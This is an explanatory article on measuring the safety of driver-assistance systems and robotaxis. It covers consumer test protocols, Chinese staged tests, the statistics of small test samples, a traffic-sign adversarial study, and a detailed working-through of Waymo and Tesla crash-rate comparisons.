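Scores from before 2026 aren't directly comparable with new ones. A system that detects the driver's hands only from the force on the steering wheel now gets no points for it, and most of the points for driver monitoring depend on detecting distraction, including phone use. The Autopilot of 2025 might lose even the five points it had. Nearly half of the cruise-control points now come from scenarios with motorcyclists, pedestrians and cyclists. But the pedestrian walks along the road ahead of the car rather than stepping out from between two vans, and responding to traffic lights is worth only 0.6 points out of 100. This is sensible for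 a protocol about motorways and roads between towns, but the protocol would be a poor test of a system that drives through cities.

Euro NCAP has also expanded its tests on public roads. Until 2025 it checked speed-limit displays on a 100-kilometre route, but it now drives each model more than 2,000 kilometres, according to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*.

Even these tests rely partly on information from manufacturers, who fill in a questionnaire about what happens when a sensor fails and supply a file on how the car monitors its driver, including the score they expect. The laboratory then checks a sample of those claims. This saves a lot of work, but part of the score then depends on what the manufacturer reports.

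### The same Mercedes, rated poor

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rates the safeguards in Level 2 systems. In March 2024, it rated one of 14 systems "acceptable", two "marginal" and 11 "poor" (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and Mercedes's DISTRONIC were all rated "poor".

None of the categories measures how well a car stays in its lane or avoids a collision. To get a "good" rating, a system must watch both the driver's eyes and hands, and warn an inattentive driver with sounds as well as lights. If warnings fail, it must bring the car to a stop. The driver must start or confirm every lane change, and mustn't be able to use the automation with emergency braking switched off. These are the ratings from IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*:

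| | Autopilot | Full Self-Driving (Beta) | DISTRONIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Poor | Poor | Marginal |
| Attention reminders | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |
| Emergency procedures | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Lane changes | Good | Poor | Good |
| Resuming after a stop | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Cooperative steering | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Use with safety features off | Poor | Poor | Poor |
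| **Overall** | **Poor** | **Poor** | **Poor** |

Full Self-Driving did worse than Autopilot on lane changes, presumably because it can change lanes without the driver's confirmation. On this scale, a system can get a lower rating because it is more capable.

The C-Class is the more surprising case, because Euro NCAP gave it the top grade seven months later. The cars weren't identical, since IIHS lists the 2022–23 American model and Euro NCAP tested a C300 Estate, but the two organisations agree quite closely where their tests overlap. Both found that the Mercedes cooperates with a driver who steers, that the Tesla doesn't, and that the Mercedes's driver monitoring is mediocre. They disagree about how much weaknesses like these should matter. The C-Class lost points for monitoring but still scored 85 out of 100 from Euro NCAP, while IIHS can rate a system "poor" overall even when several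 categories are "good", as it did with a Nissan system that had four "good" ratings.

Mercedes responded that the method "does not assess the performance of the driver assistance systems", according to Fox Business' *Tesla Autopilot, similar automated driving systems rated 'poor' by safety group*. This is correct, and IIHS doesn't claim otherwise. It argues that partial automation is a convenience with no proven safety benefit, so the priority is preventing misuse.

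The age of these ratings is now a bigger problem. The Tesla ratings apply to software version 2023.7.10. Tesla later revised Autopilot as part of a recall, and IIHS said in March 2024 that it would test the update, according to Claims Journal. In January 2026, the IIHS table still listed the 2023 version. Version 15 of Full Self-Driving has a different network and may well monitor drivers differently, so the ratings are of very little use for judging it.

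### Dongchedi closes a motorway

In July 2025 the Chinese car outlet Dongchedi tested whether cars with driver assistance crash, which the safeguard ratings don't measure. It worked with the state broadcaster CCTV, according to Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025). It closed a motorway for several days and drove 36 models into six staged dangers, including a construction zone at night and a wild boar on the road, as Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) describes. A second test put 26 cars through nine city scenarios, according to Davidson's *Huge Chinese self-driving test puts 26 cars including Teslas through 234 simulations* (2025). Despite the word "simulations" in the title, this test used real cars on real streets, with mannequins in place of children.

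Each car attempted each scenario once and either passed or failed. iChongqing reports that no model passed every scenario and that the average pass rate was 35.74%. On the motorway, 15 of the 36 models failed every scenario, and 47% of the cars passed the night-time construction zone. In the city, 58% stopped for a child who ran into the road.

Two 2023 Teslas, a Model X and a Model 3, came first and second on the motorway, each passing five of the six scenarios. No other car passed more than three, and Xiaomi's SU7 Ultra passed one, according to ChinaEVHome's *Tesla Responds to Dongchedi Test* (2025). In the city, the Model X passed eight of nine scenarios and the Model 3 passed five.

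(Electrek's headline gives "216 crashes" for the motorway test. That is the number of runs, 36 × 6, and the Teslas alone passed ten of them.)

InsideEVs' *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Outperforms Rivals In China's Toughest Test Yet* notes that test drivers seem to have supervised throughout with their hands on the wheel. But they didn't stop the cars from hitting things, though an attentive owner often might have.

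After coming first, Tesla said that rankings were not the goal. Elon Musk added that the cars had managed it without local training data, because China restricts data exports, and that Tesla was adding data from its simulator and test tracks "to achieve 6/6". If a company trains its software on the six known scenarios, a perfect score in a repeat of the test may not mean that its cars have become better at handling other scenarios.

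The most serious weakness is the single attempt. Dongchedi described the test as an educational programme for the public, and one attempt is enough to show drivers that a car with assistance switched on can run over a mannequin. But news reports treated the results as a ranking, which would require many more attempts.

### How little a few runs show

Suppose a car has a probability *p* of failing each time it meets a certain danger, and the runs are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

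*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For five runs, *p* is about 0.45, so five runs without a collision are compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to about 45%. A car that hit the pedestrian 45% of the time would still have a one-in-twenty chance of stopping five times in a row. The approximation 3/*n* works well for the long drives in an approval test but is too rough for five runs, where it gives 60%.

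| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single pass in Dongchedi's test therefore shows almost nothing about how reliably that car handles that scenario. A single failure shows just as little, since a car that usually passes will sometimes fail.

The two Teslas illustrate this. On the motorway, the Model 3 hit the boar but got through the construction zone, and the Model X did the reverse. Their hardware or software may have differed in a way that mattered, or each car might have done the opposite on the next attempt. In the city, the Model X passed three more scenarios than the Model 3. If the two were equally good, and chance alone decided each scenario in which their results differed, a gap of three or more would still occur at least a quarter of the time.

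Tesla's lead over the other brands is harder to explain by luck. A car with a 50% chance of passing each motorway scenario would pass at least five of six about 11% of the time, and two such cars would both do it about 1% of the time. The test is good evidence that these Teslas handled these six situations better than most of their rivals did. It is even better evidence about the group as a whole, because the 47% pass rate in the construction zone comes from 36 different cars and no single lucky run could change it much. The results show fairly clearly whether driver assistance in China could be trusted near roadworks in mid-2025, but they are almost no help in choosing between a car that passed two scenarios and one that passed three.

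Testers can learn more from each run by measuring the car's performance instead of only counting passes. If a car stops 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 metres short of a dummy on three runs, testers have good reason to expect a similar result on the fourth, even though three passes alone would allow a failure rate of 63%. Euro NCAP's pothole test takes this approach, and three runs are enough to get a reasonable average for the force on a steering wheel. Measuring doesn't help much when a car occasionally fails to recognise the dummy at all, because the runs in which it did recognise the dummy may look normal.

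Companies can run far more tests than outsiders can. Tesla's *Article 39* page, which presents evidence for an exemption from European rules, reports more than 230,000 scenario tests of Full Self-Driving in six European cities, with no safety-critical events. If the tests were independent, the upper limit on the rate of such events would be about 1.3 per 100,000 tests. EU countries may vote on approving the system on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

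Tesla's tests were encounters with traffic lights, roundabouts, crosswalks and other fixed features of the road. Tesla chose the routes and decided what counted as safety-critical. The pass rate was "99%+", which leaves room for up to 2,300 encounters that the car didn't pass. Tesla had plenty of runs, but mostly in ordinary situations, and many ordinary crosswalks can't replace a staged test of a child running into the road. Dongchedi tested rarer dangers, but with too few runs.

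### Traffic signs that fooled models but not cars

Researchers have known for years that small physical changes to a traffic sign, or near it, can make a neural network misread it. Most studies of these attacks used models that the researchers could download. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested known attacks on cars that people can buy. The paper calls this the first large-scale measurement of its kind.

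The feature under test was traffic sign recognition, which is convenient to study from outside because the car shows the signs it recognises on the dashboard. Some attacks aim to hide a real sign from the car, and others aim to make it recognise a sign that isn't there.

The results varied a lot between cars. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of one commercial system, but they often failed elsewhere. Overall, the attacks worked much less often than the earlier research had suggested.

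The researchers say this is probably because many commercial systems use "spatial memorization", meaning that once the car has recognised a sign, it keeps the result until it has passed the sign's position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it, because a single failure is enough for the sign to appear on the dashboard and stay there.

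Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an attack hides the sign in 90% of camera images, and the car has 20 separate chances to recognise it as it approaches. A researcher who scores individual images would report 90% success. If the images were independent, the attack would hide the sign from the whole system only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the time. (Successive images look alike, so the real drop would probably be smaller.)

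For false signs, memory can have the opposite effect and make the car easier to fool. If the model wrongly recognises a sign in 5% of images and a single recognition is enough, the chance of at least one in 20 images is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The study therefore proposes new measures of success that account for memory in both kinds of attack.

Memory may be only one reason for the difference. Commercial models were trained on different data than the open ones. Euro NCAP found that both the Model S and the C-Class combine speed limits from a map with those read by the camera, so a car might show the right limit even if its camera misses the sign. An outside test can show that an attack failed, but separating these causes takes further experiments.

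Some of these cars may have shared the open models' weakness and still shown the right sign because another part of the system compensated for it. Researchers who tested only the models could not have discovered that.

### Why nobody does this to a robotaxi

All of these tests require control of the car. Euro NCAP's laboratories choose its speed, cover its sensors, turn its steering wheel and repeat the run. They need a car with every relevant assistance option, including those sold by subscription, and anyone with enough money can get such a car from Tesla or Mercedes.

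A Waymo passenger controls almost nothing except the destination, and can't choose the lane or the speed. Covering a lidar would be tampering with somebody else's vehicle. Pushing a dummy in front of a taxi on a public street could injure the passengers or cause a crash behind it. Outsiders would need the company's cooperation to test on a closed track, and the company could then choose the car, the software version and which results to publish.

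Some of the tests would also make little sense for a driverless taxi. Euro NCAP and IIHS give many of their points for keeping a driver attentive, and the pothole test needs a steering wheel, which the Cybercab doesn't have. Consumer ratings exist mainly to help people choose a car, and they put pressure on manufacturers who want to sell one. Robotaxi companies don't face that pressure in the same form, so they have less reason to lend out a vehicle for a test it might fail in public.

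Riders can still film their trips, and a video of a car driving past a stopped school bus proves that the car can make that mistake. But riders can't arrange the 299 correctly handled encounters with school buses that would show a failure rate below 1%, and people are more likely to post a bad trip than an uneventful one. A regulator could order staged tests as a condition of a permit. Without such an order, the main independent evidence about how safely a robotaxi drives comes from its ordinary trips. Nobody controls what the cars meet on those trips, but the fleet covers millions of miles.

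## Waymo against human drivers: a crash-rate study worked through

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven, so comparing robotaxis with human drivers requires crash and mileage counts for both. These counts are hard to match because human drivers don't report many of their crashes, while robotaxi companies have had to report minor ones that nobody else would. The July 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues is useful to work through because they published crashes and miles for each city and year, so readers can check the arithmetic and test different assumptions.

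### The order behind the data

The robotaxi crash data come from reports under the Standing General Order (SGO), which NHTSA first issued in June 2021 to look for defects rather than to calculate crash rates. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires companies to report certain crashes on public roads if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so switching it off just before a crash doesn't exempt the crash from reporting.

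A company has five days to report a crash in which somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For systems at Level 3 and above, the deadline also applies to crashes in which a vehicle is towed away. Companies must also file monthly reports of property-damage crashes for these systems, but not for Level 2 systems such as Autopilot.

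The 2025 amendment took effect on 16 June and narrowed the monthly category. Companies used to report any physical contact. Now they must report it only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or struck something itself. If another driver gently bumps a waiting robotaxi, the company no longer has to report it. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) adds that a company no longer has to report a crash that another company has already reported. The number of reports could therefore fall in mid-2025 even if the cars drove as before.

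Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three things confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and parts of the crash narrative.

### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

Teoh and colleagues used reports from July 2021 to December 2024, all from before the amendment. They cut them down in four steps:

1. They merged duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. Cruise and its owner General Motors had both reported the same crashes, for example, as had Waymo and the contractor that managed its test drivers.
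2. They removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. Two more had no usable narrative, which left 736.
3. They read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. The answer was "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577. They kept both the "yes" and the "maybe" group.
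4. To calculate a rate, they kept only Waymo crashes with no human driver in the car. There were 64.

The third step, deciding which crashes were reportable, matters most. The researchers asked whether an ordinary person would have reported the crash if the car had no sensors or company name on the door. They didn't use a simple damage threshold because a robotaxi has expensive sensors in exposed places, and a light knock can cost thousands of dollars and leave the car unable to drive itself. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but usually not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree on a case, and all three discussed it if they didn't.

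The human crash rate comes from police-reported crashes in the same urban areas of California, Arizona and Texas, and mileage data from the Federal Highway Administration. It excludes interstates and freeways, where driverless Waymo cars did not yet drive.

### The rate and its margin of error

Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in 49.957 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 901,525 in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate is 0.32 times the human rate, which gives the figure of 68% fewer crashes per mile.

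With 900,000 human crashes, chance hardly affects the human rate, so nearly all of the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64. A standard approximation for the 95% interval is

0.32 × *e*^(±1.96/√64)

This gives 0.25 to 0.40, the same interval that Teoh and colleagues report. If chance is the only source of error, Waymo's cars had 60% to 75% fewer crashes. The interval doesn't account for misjudged narratives or a poorly chosen group of human drivers.

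### City by city

Waymo and human drivers split their miles differently across the four cities. Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles but 10% of Waymo's, while San Francisco accounts for 12% of the human miles and 32% of Waymo's. San Francisco has the lowest human crash rate of the four, so using the overall human rate of 4.06 as the benchmark slightly favors Waymo.

Multiplying the human rate in each city by Waymo's mileage there corrects this, because it gives the number of crashes that human drivers would have had over the same miles. The last column of this table is not in the study but is calculated from its figures.

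| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Crashes expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 131 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 38 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 21 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 2 |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 192 |

The 64 crashes are 67% fewer than the 192 expected, so the correction hardly changes the result. Matching by year as well as city gives 206 expected crashes, or 69% fewer. This second estimate is less trustworthy because the recorded human mileage in Phoenix fell by almost a fifth in 2024 while crashes barely changed. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the state reported mileage.

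Waymo's crash rate in Austin was about 4% higher than the human rate, but it is based on only two crashes. The exact 95% interval for two crashes in 0.555 million miles runs from 0.44 to 13.0 per million, so Waymo's true rate there could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate. With one crash fewer, Waymo's measured rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

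In San Francisco the difference was only 35%, and allowing for chance alone, it could be anywhere from 4% to 56%. This comparison is probably unfair to Waymo, because its cars drove mostly in the city itself, while the human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding places.

### How wrong could the coding be?

Teoh and colleagues call the subjective coding perhaps the study's main limitation. Their tables make it possible to test how much depends on it.

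Waymo had 372 driverless incidents in the final sample of 736. If all of them counted, its rate would be 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. If only the 25 definite "yes" cases counted, it would have had 87% fewer crashes than the 192 expected at the human rate. The coding could therefore reverse the result in principle, but the researchers would have had to count 192 incidents, three times as many as they did, just to erase the difference.

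An independent check suggests their error was much smaller than that. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model code the narratives using written criteria. On a sample restricted to match the IIHS one, the model classed 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for Teoh and colleagues. If Waymo's driverless count rose in the same proportion, it would go from 64 to about 79, still 59% below the expected 192.

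The narratives are a harder problem because the companies write them. Jang compared them with the separate data fields in each report. In 46% of the crashes where those fields named a police agency, the model had coded the crash as not reportable because the narrative didn't mention the police. People reading the same narratives could miss the same crashes.

Teoh and colleagues believe they erred in the other direction. The SGO data showed police involvement in only 68% of the crashes they coded as clearly reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases. Police involvement was more common in the crashes they judged more reportable, which supports the coding. The figures also suggest that the police never heard about some of the crashes counted against Waymo, while the human total includes only crashes that the police did hear about.

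### Empty cars and slow streets

Waymo's advantage is larger for crashes that injured somebody. It had 0.28 of these per million miles, 81% fewer than the 1.49 for human drivers. This is partly because a robotaxi often has nobody in it. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, and 25 of those caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes in which it had passengers.

Jang estimated how much empty cars contribute to the gap in injury rates, using crashes severe enough to involve an airbag, a tow or more than a minor complaint of pain. Somebody was hurt in 66% of human drivers' crashes and 28% of driverless cars' crashes. The rate for driverless cars with passengers was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. The adjustment isn't perfect, because a car carrying a passenger may take different routes from an empty one on its way to a pickup.

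Whether to correct for this depends on the question. For a pedestrian or another driver, it makes no difference that the Waymo was empty. Across a whole city, fewer people in cars means fewer people who can get hurt, but Teoh and colleagues point out that robotaxis could cancel this benefit by adding traffic. Empty cars can explain fewer injuries but not the lower number of crashes.

The crashes also differed in where and when they happened. Nearly half of Waymo's were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and 41% of Waymo's happened in the dark, compared with 27%. We can't tell from these percentages whether Waymo drove more on slower streets, which would have made its job easier, or more at night, which would have made it harder, because they describe crashes and not miles driven. Nobody has human mileage for these cities by speed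 limit or time of day, so the researchers couldn't adjust for either.

Finally, the human crash rate includes crashes by people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is the right standard for estimating what happens when a robotaxi replaces an average driver. It is a lower standard than the competent and careful driver in the UN rules for Drive Pilot. Teoh and colleagues also say that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a robotaxi service "safe".

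They answer these objections as a group by pointing out that studies with different methods and weaknesses have reached similar results, including 64% fewer crashes for Google's earlier test cars and 55% fewer over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. They also warn that their result may not hold for other companies or in places where Waymo has not yet driven.

### Which crashes became rarer

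Waymo's cars drove into the vehicle ahead twice in 50 million miles, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. They also had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes. Other drivers hit them from behind 13 times, 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, but the interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.35 to 1.03, so there may be no real difference. In 54 of the 64 crashes, the researchers judged that the Waymo was not the main contributor.

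Jang reached a similar conclusion without using mileage, by comparing how often a vehicle strikes others with how often others strike it. If being hit from behind is mostly bad luck, it happens in proportion to the time a car spends in traffic, so the number of such hits can stand in for mileage. Human drivers in two-car rear-end crashes strike and get struck equally often, so their ratio is 1. In the IIHS data, Waymo's vehicles struck another vehicle twice and were struck 13 times, a ratio of about 0.15. In Jang's data, which include other companies, the ratio was 0.12 in the more severe crashes.

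A car that brakes abruptly is more likely to be hit from behind, so this kind of poor driving would make the ratio look better. Jang looked for signs of this and found that the robotaxis in rear-end crashes were not stationary more often than human-driven cars were, which is mildly reassuring.

The study's 50 million miles include too few crashes with pedestrians and cyclists to compare Waymo with human drivers reliably. The single pedestrian crash is consistent with a ratio anywhere from 0.03 to 1.69. The three cyclist crashes give a ratio of 1.19, with a plausible range of 0.38 to 3.69.

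### Why the study can't rank companies

The reports covered other companies too. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) lists the number of crashes that people would probably have reported to the police: 89 for Waymo, 50 for Cruise, 10 for Zoox (Amazon's robotaxi company) and 10 for all others. These counts can't rank the companies without the miles each one drove. If Zoox had driven one million miles, its rate would be 10 crashes per million miles, far worse than the human rate. If it had driven 20 million, its rate would be 0.5, well below Waymo's.

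Only Waymo published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, and only for cars without a human driver. No rate can therefore be calculated even for Waymo's other 25 crashes, which involved cars with a supervising driver. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that counts of reported incidents don't separate how a system behaves from how much and where it drives.

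The study's percentages of serious crashes don't establish whether Cruise drove worse than Waymo. Of Cruise's reported crashes, 35% were serious enough to count, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise's percentage could be higher because it drove worse, but also because it had fewer minor crashes or reported fewer of them. Cruise's driverless crashes were also mostly in San Francisco in 2023, while Waymo's were mostly in 2024 and happened as often in Phoenix as in San Francisco.

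Jang's approach can include every company because it compares the types of crashes rather than how many there were. For instance, the share of crashes that involved left turns across oncoming traffic was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. But a share can be small because other kinds of crashes were common, so the comparison can't show who crashes less.

The data can also mislead comparisons between companies. Waymo and Cruise filled in the operator field differently, so a search for driverless crashes using the value "none" returns 455 Waymo crashes and one other. Tow-aways are also unreliable because companies often tow robotaxis that could be driven by hand. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the robotaxi was towed, against 159 in which the other vehicle was.

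For a short period, outsiders had mileage data for two companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used figures that Waymo and Cruise had filed with a California regulator. In San Francisco, Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than the human ride-hail drivers in the comparison, and Cruise had significantly more. Waymo had about a million driverless miles at that point and Cruise about three-quarters of a million. The study does compare two stacks, but both were early versions in one city, and Cruise's service no longer exists.

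Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and place, separately for driverless and supervised cars. They also say that reading narratives by hand can't continue as fleets grow.

### Waymo's own analysis

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities, more than five times the mileage in the IIHS study. It counts only crashes with a clearer outcome, which avoids having to judge what a reasonable person would report. The expected numbers here are for average human drivers over the same distance, calculated from the reductions Waymo reports.

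| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for humans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

With more miles, the figures for people outside cars are much more reliable. Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93, and 9 that injured cyclists, where they would have had 65. The airbag figure is also less open to the objection about empty cars, because a Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

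Waymo builds its human benchmark from police reports and mileage in the counties where it drives, without freeways. It then makes two adjustments. For injury crashes, it assumes that people fail to report 32%, so it divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. It also weights the human rate by location. If *w*ᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles in a small area *i* and *h*ᵢ is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is

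*B* = Σ *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ

This is the same correction as the one for cities above, applied to small parts of each city. It has a very large effect in San Francisco, as the injury crash rates from the two analyses show:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Humans (IIHS) | Humans (Waymo) | Waymo's cars (IIHS) | Waymo's cars (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
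| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 0 | 0.52 |

In Phoenix, the 32% correction accounts for the whole difference between the two human rates, since 1.33/0.68 is 1.96. In San Francisco, it raises the lower rate only from 1.27 to 1.87, while the higher rate is 6.71. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from comparing Waymo with people who drive on the same dense city streets instead of across the whole region. Using the same streets seems fairer, but this choice of benchmark can more than triple the human rate.

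Waymo also counts more injuries in its own crashes than Teoh and colleagues did, because it includes minor ones that they thought nobody would report. Its figure for the human rate is higher too, so the two analyses find nearly the same overall reduction, 82% and 81%. They differ more on individual cities. Waymo calculates 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Phoenix, while the IIHS figures give about 75% and 81%.

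A deliberately harsh test of Waymo compares its own, higher injury counts with the lower human rates from IIHS, without correcting for location or unreported crashes. Neither Waymo nor IIHS makes this calculation. In the four cities that both cover, human drivers would have had about 373 injury crashes over Waymo's miles, while Waymo had about 175, or 53% fewer. The true difference is almost certainly larger.

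The serious-injury figure needs more caution because it is based on only three Waymo crashes, and one more would noticeably change it. Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes, and if it can't get a report in time, it marks the case as "unknown" instead of counting it.

Waymo's researchers published the method in peer-reviewed papers, the most recent covering 56.7 million miles. The newer totals use the same method but appear on Waymo's website, with data files that anyone can download to repeat the calculation. Nobody outside the company can check the mileage itself this way. The IIHS study also depends on Waymo's mileage, and Teoh and Kidd have worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for this type of study, so the two analyses aren't fully independent.

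Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also question how far the results extend, objecting that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. The comparison still doesn't include freeways, so it can't show whether Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes made its cars more dangerous there. It also misses most of the school-bus violations, because it counts only crashes and most of those violations didn't cause one.

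The figures also combine every software release and both generations of hardware. Waymo correctly argues that splitting up the miles would leave too few crashes in each group, but a bad release on the road for two months would barely change a six-year average. The crash rate describes the service over that whole period, and the current stack accounts for only part of it.

### What insurance claims add

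Comparisons based on insurance claims don't rely on police reports or the SGO. A study by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. As summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the study found that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall.

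The study also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which often have automatic emergency braking and similar features. This comparison helps show whether Waymo's advantage came simply from having newer vehicles. The reductions were 86% and 90%, almost as large as before.

Liability claims are closer to a measure of fault than crash counts are, because they concern harm that someone wants the driver's insurer to pay for. That probably explains why the reductions are larger than the 68% in the IIHS study, which includes every crash where somebody else ran into a Waymo. But the numbers also depend on whether people choose to claim and whether insurers agree to pay. Somebody hit by a large company's robotaxi may be more likely to claim than somebody hit by a neighbour, which would make Waymo look worse than it is.

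### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

None of these analyses shows whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles of the IIHS study. At the human rate in the same data, the expected number would be about 1.1, and a fleet with that rate would have none about a third of the time by chance.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how many miles a fleet must drive without a death to show, at the 95% level, that its death rate is no higher than the human one. They used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as one test run, the formula for runs without a failure gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

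Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 4 million a week, so it should have passed 275 million in July. But Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million assumes no deaths, and a death counts whoever caused the crash. With one death, the same standard requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a meaningful result on deaths, which it includes in its "serious injury or worse" category without showing them separately.

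The national death rate isn't an ideal benchmark for city streets either. In the IIHS data, about 2.2 human-driven vehicles per 100 million miles were in a fatal crash. Using that rate would reduce the required distance without a death to about 136 million miles. The two rates aren't interchangeable, though, because the IIHS figure counts vehicles in fatal crashes and the national one counts people killed.

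Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet with some fatal crashes would have to drive to show that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. If its true rate were 20% lower, it would need to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference at 95% confidence. That would take more than 50 years at Waymo's current pace. A 20% improvement is hard to detect because it is small compared with the random variation in such rare events.

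Waymo's results for injuries suggest that the reduction in deaths could be much larger. If the true reduction were 80%, about 578 million miles would give an 87% chance of success (using exact probabilities, because Kalra and Paddock's approximation fails with so few deaths). Waymo would reach that total around the end of 2027. By then, much of the evidence would come from software Waymo had long since replaced, a problem Kalra and Paddock foresaw for any test that takes years.

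## Tesla's figures, and the attempt to set them beside Waymo's

Tesla publishes crash rates for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, that cover far more miles than Waymo's. Its executives have used them to claim that the system is up to ten times safer than a human driver. But a person was in the driver's seat for all of those miles, and the counts support a much smaller claim.

### What Tesla counts

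Tesla classifies collisions using data the car records. A collision is "major" if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys, and "minor" if no restraint deploys but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A collision counts against FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact, even if the driver took over just before the crash.

The main comparison group is Teslas driven by hand with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Tesla separates four kinds of road: limited-access highways, arterials (other main roads), urban collectors (busier town streets) and local streets. The table covers major collisions in North America from January to October 2025 for cars with the AI4 computer. The last row adds up Tesla's counts.

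| Road | FSD miles (millions) | FSD collisions | FSD rate per million miles | Hand-driven rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1,206 | 142 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 45% fewer |
| Arterial | 201 | 29 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 69% fewer |
| Urban collector | 423 | 162 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 50% fewer |
| Local | 82 | 49 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% fewer |
| All | 1,912 | 382 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 61% fewer |

The overall difference of 61% is larger than the difference on three of the four kinds of road, because 63% of FSD's miles were on highways, compared with 46% of the hand-driven miles. At the hand-driven collision rate for each kind of road, FSD's miles would have led to about 753 major collisions. FSD had 382, which is 49% fewer, and this is a fairer figure than 61%.

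Tesla acknowledges that it can't adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that the results are associations rather than proof of cause. On urban collectors, FSD's rate fell by 43% from 2024 to 2025, while the hand-driven rate fell by 2%. Better software is a likely reason, though the people using FSD and the places where they use it may also have changed.

### The average American car

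Tesla's public claims use a different comparison. According to Electrek, Tesla's safety page in spring 2026 gave one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, a factor of eight. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an investor newsletter, reports that Tesla was claiming a factor of nine by November.

Tesla calculates the US figure by dividing the miles driven by all American vehicles by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. The totals are about 3.3 trillion miles and nearly 5 million vehicles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

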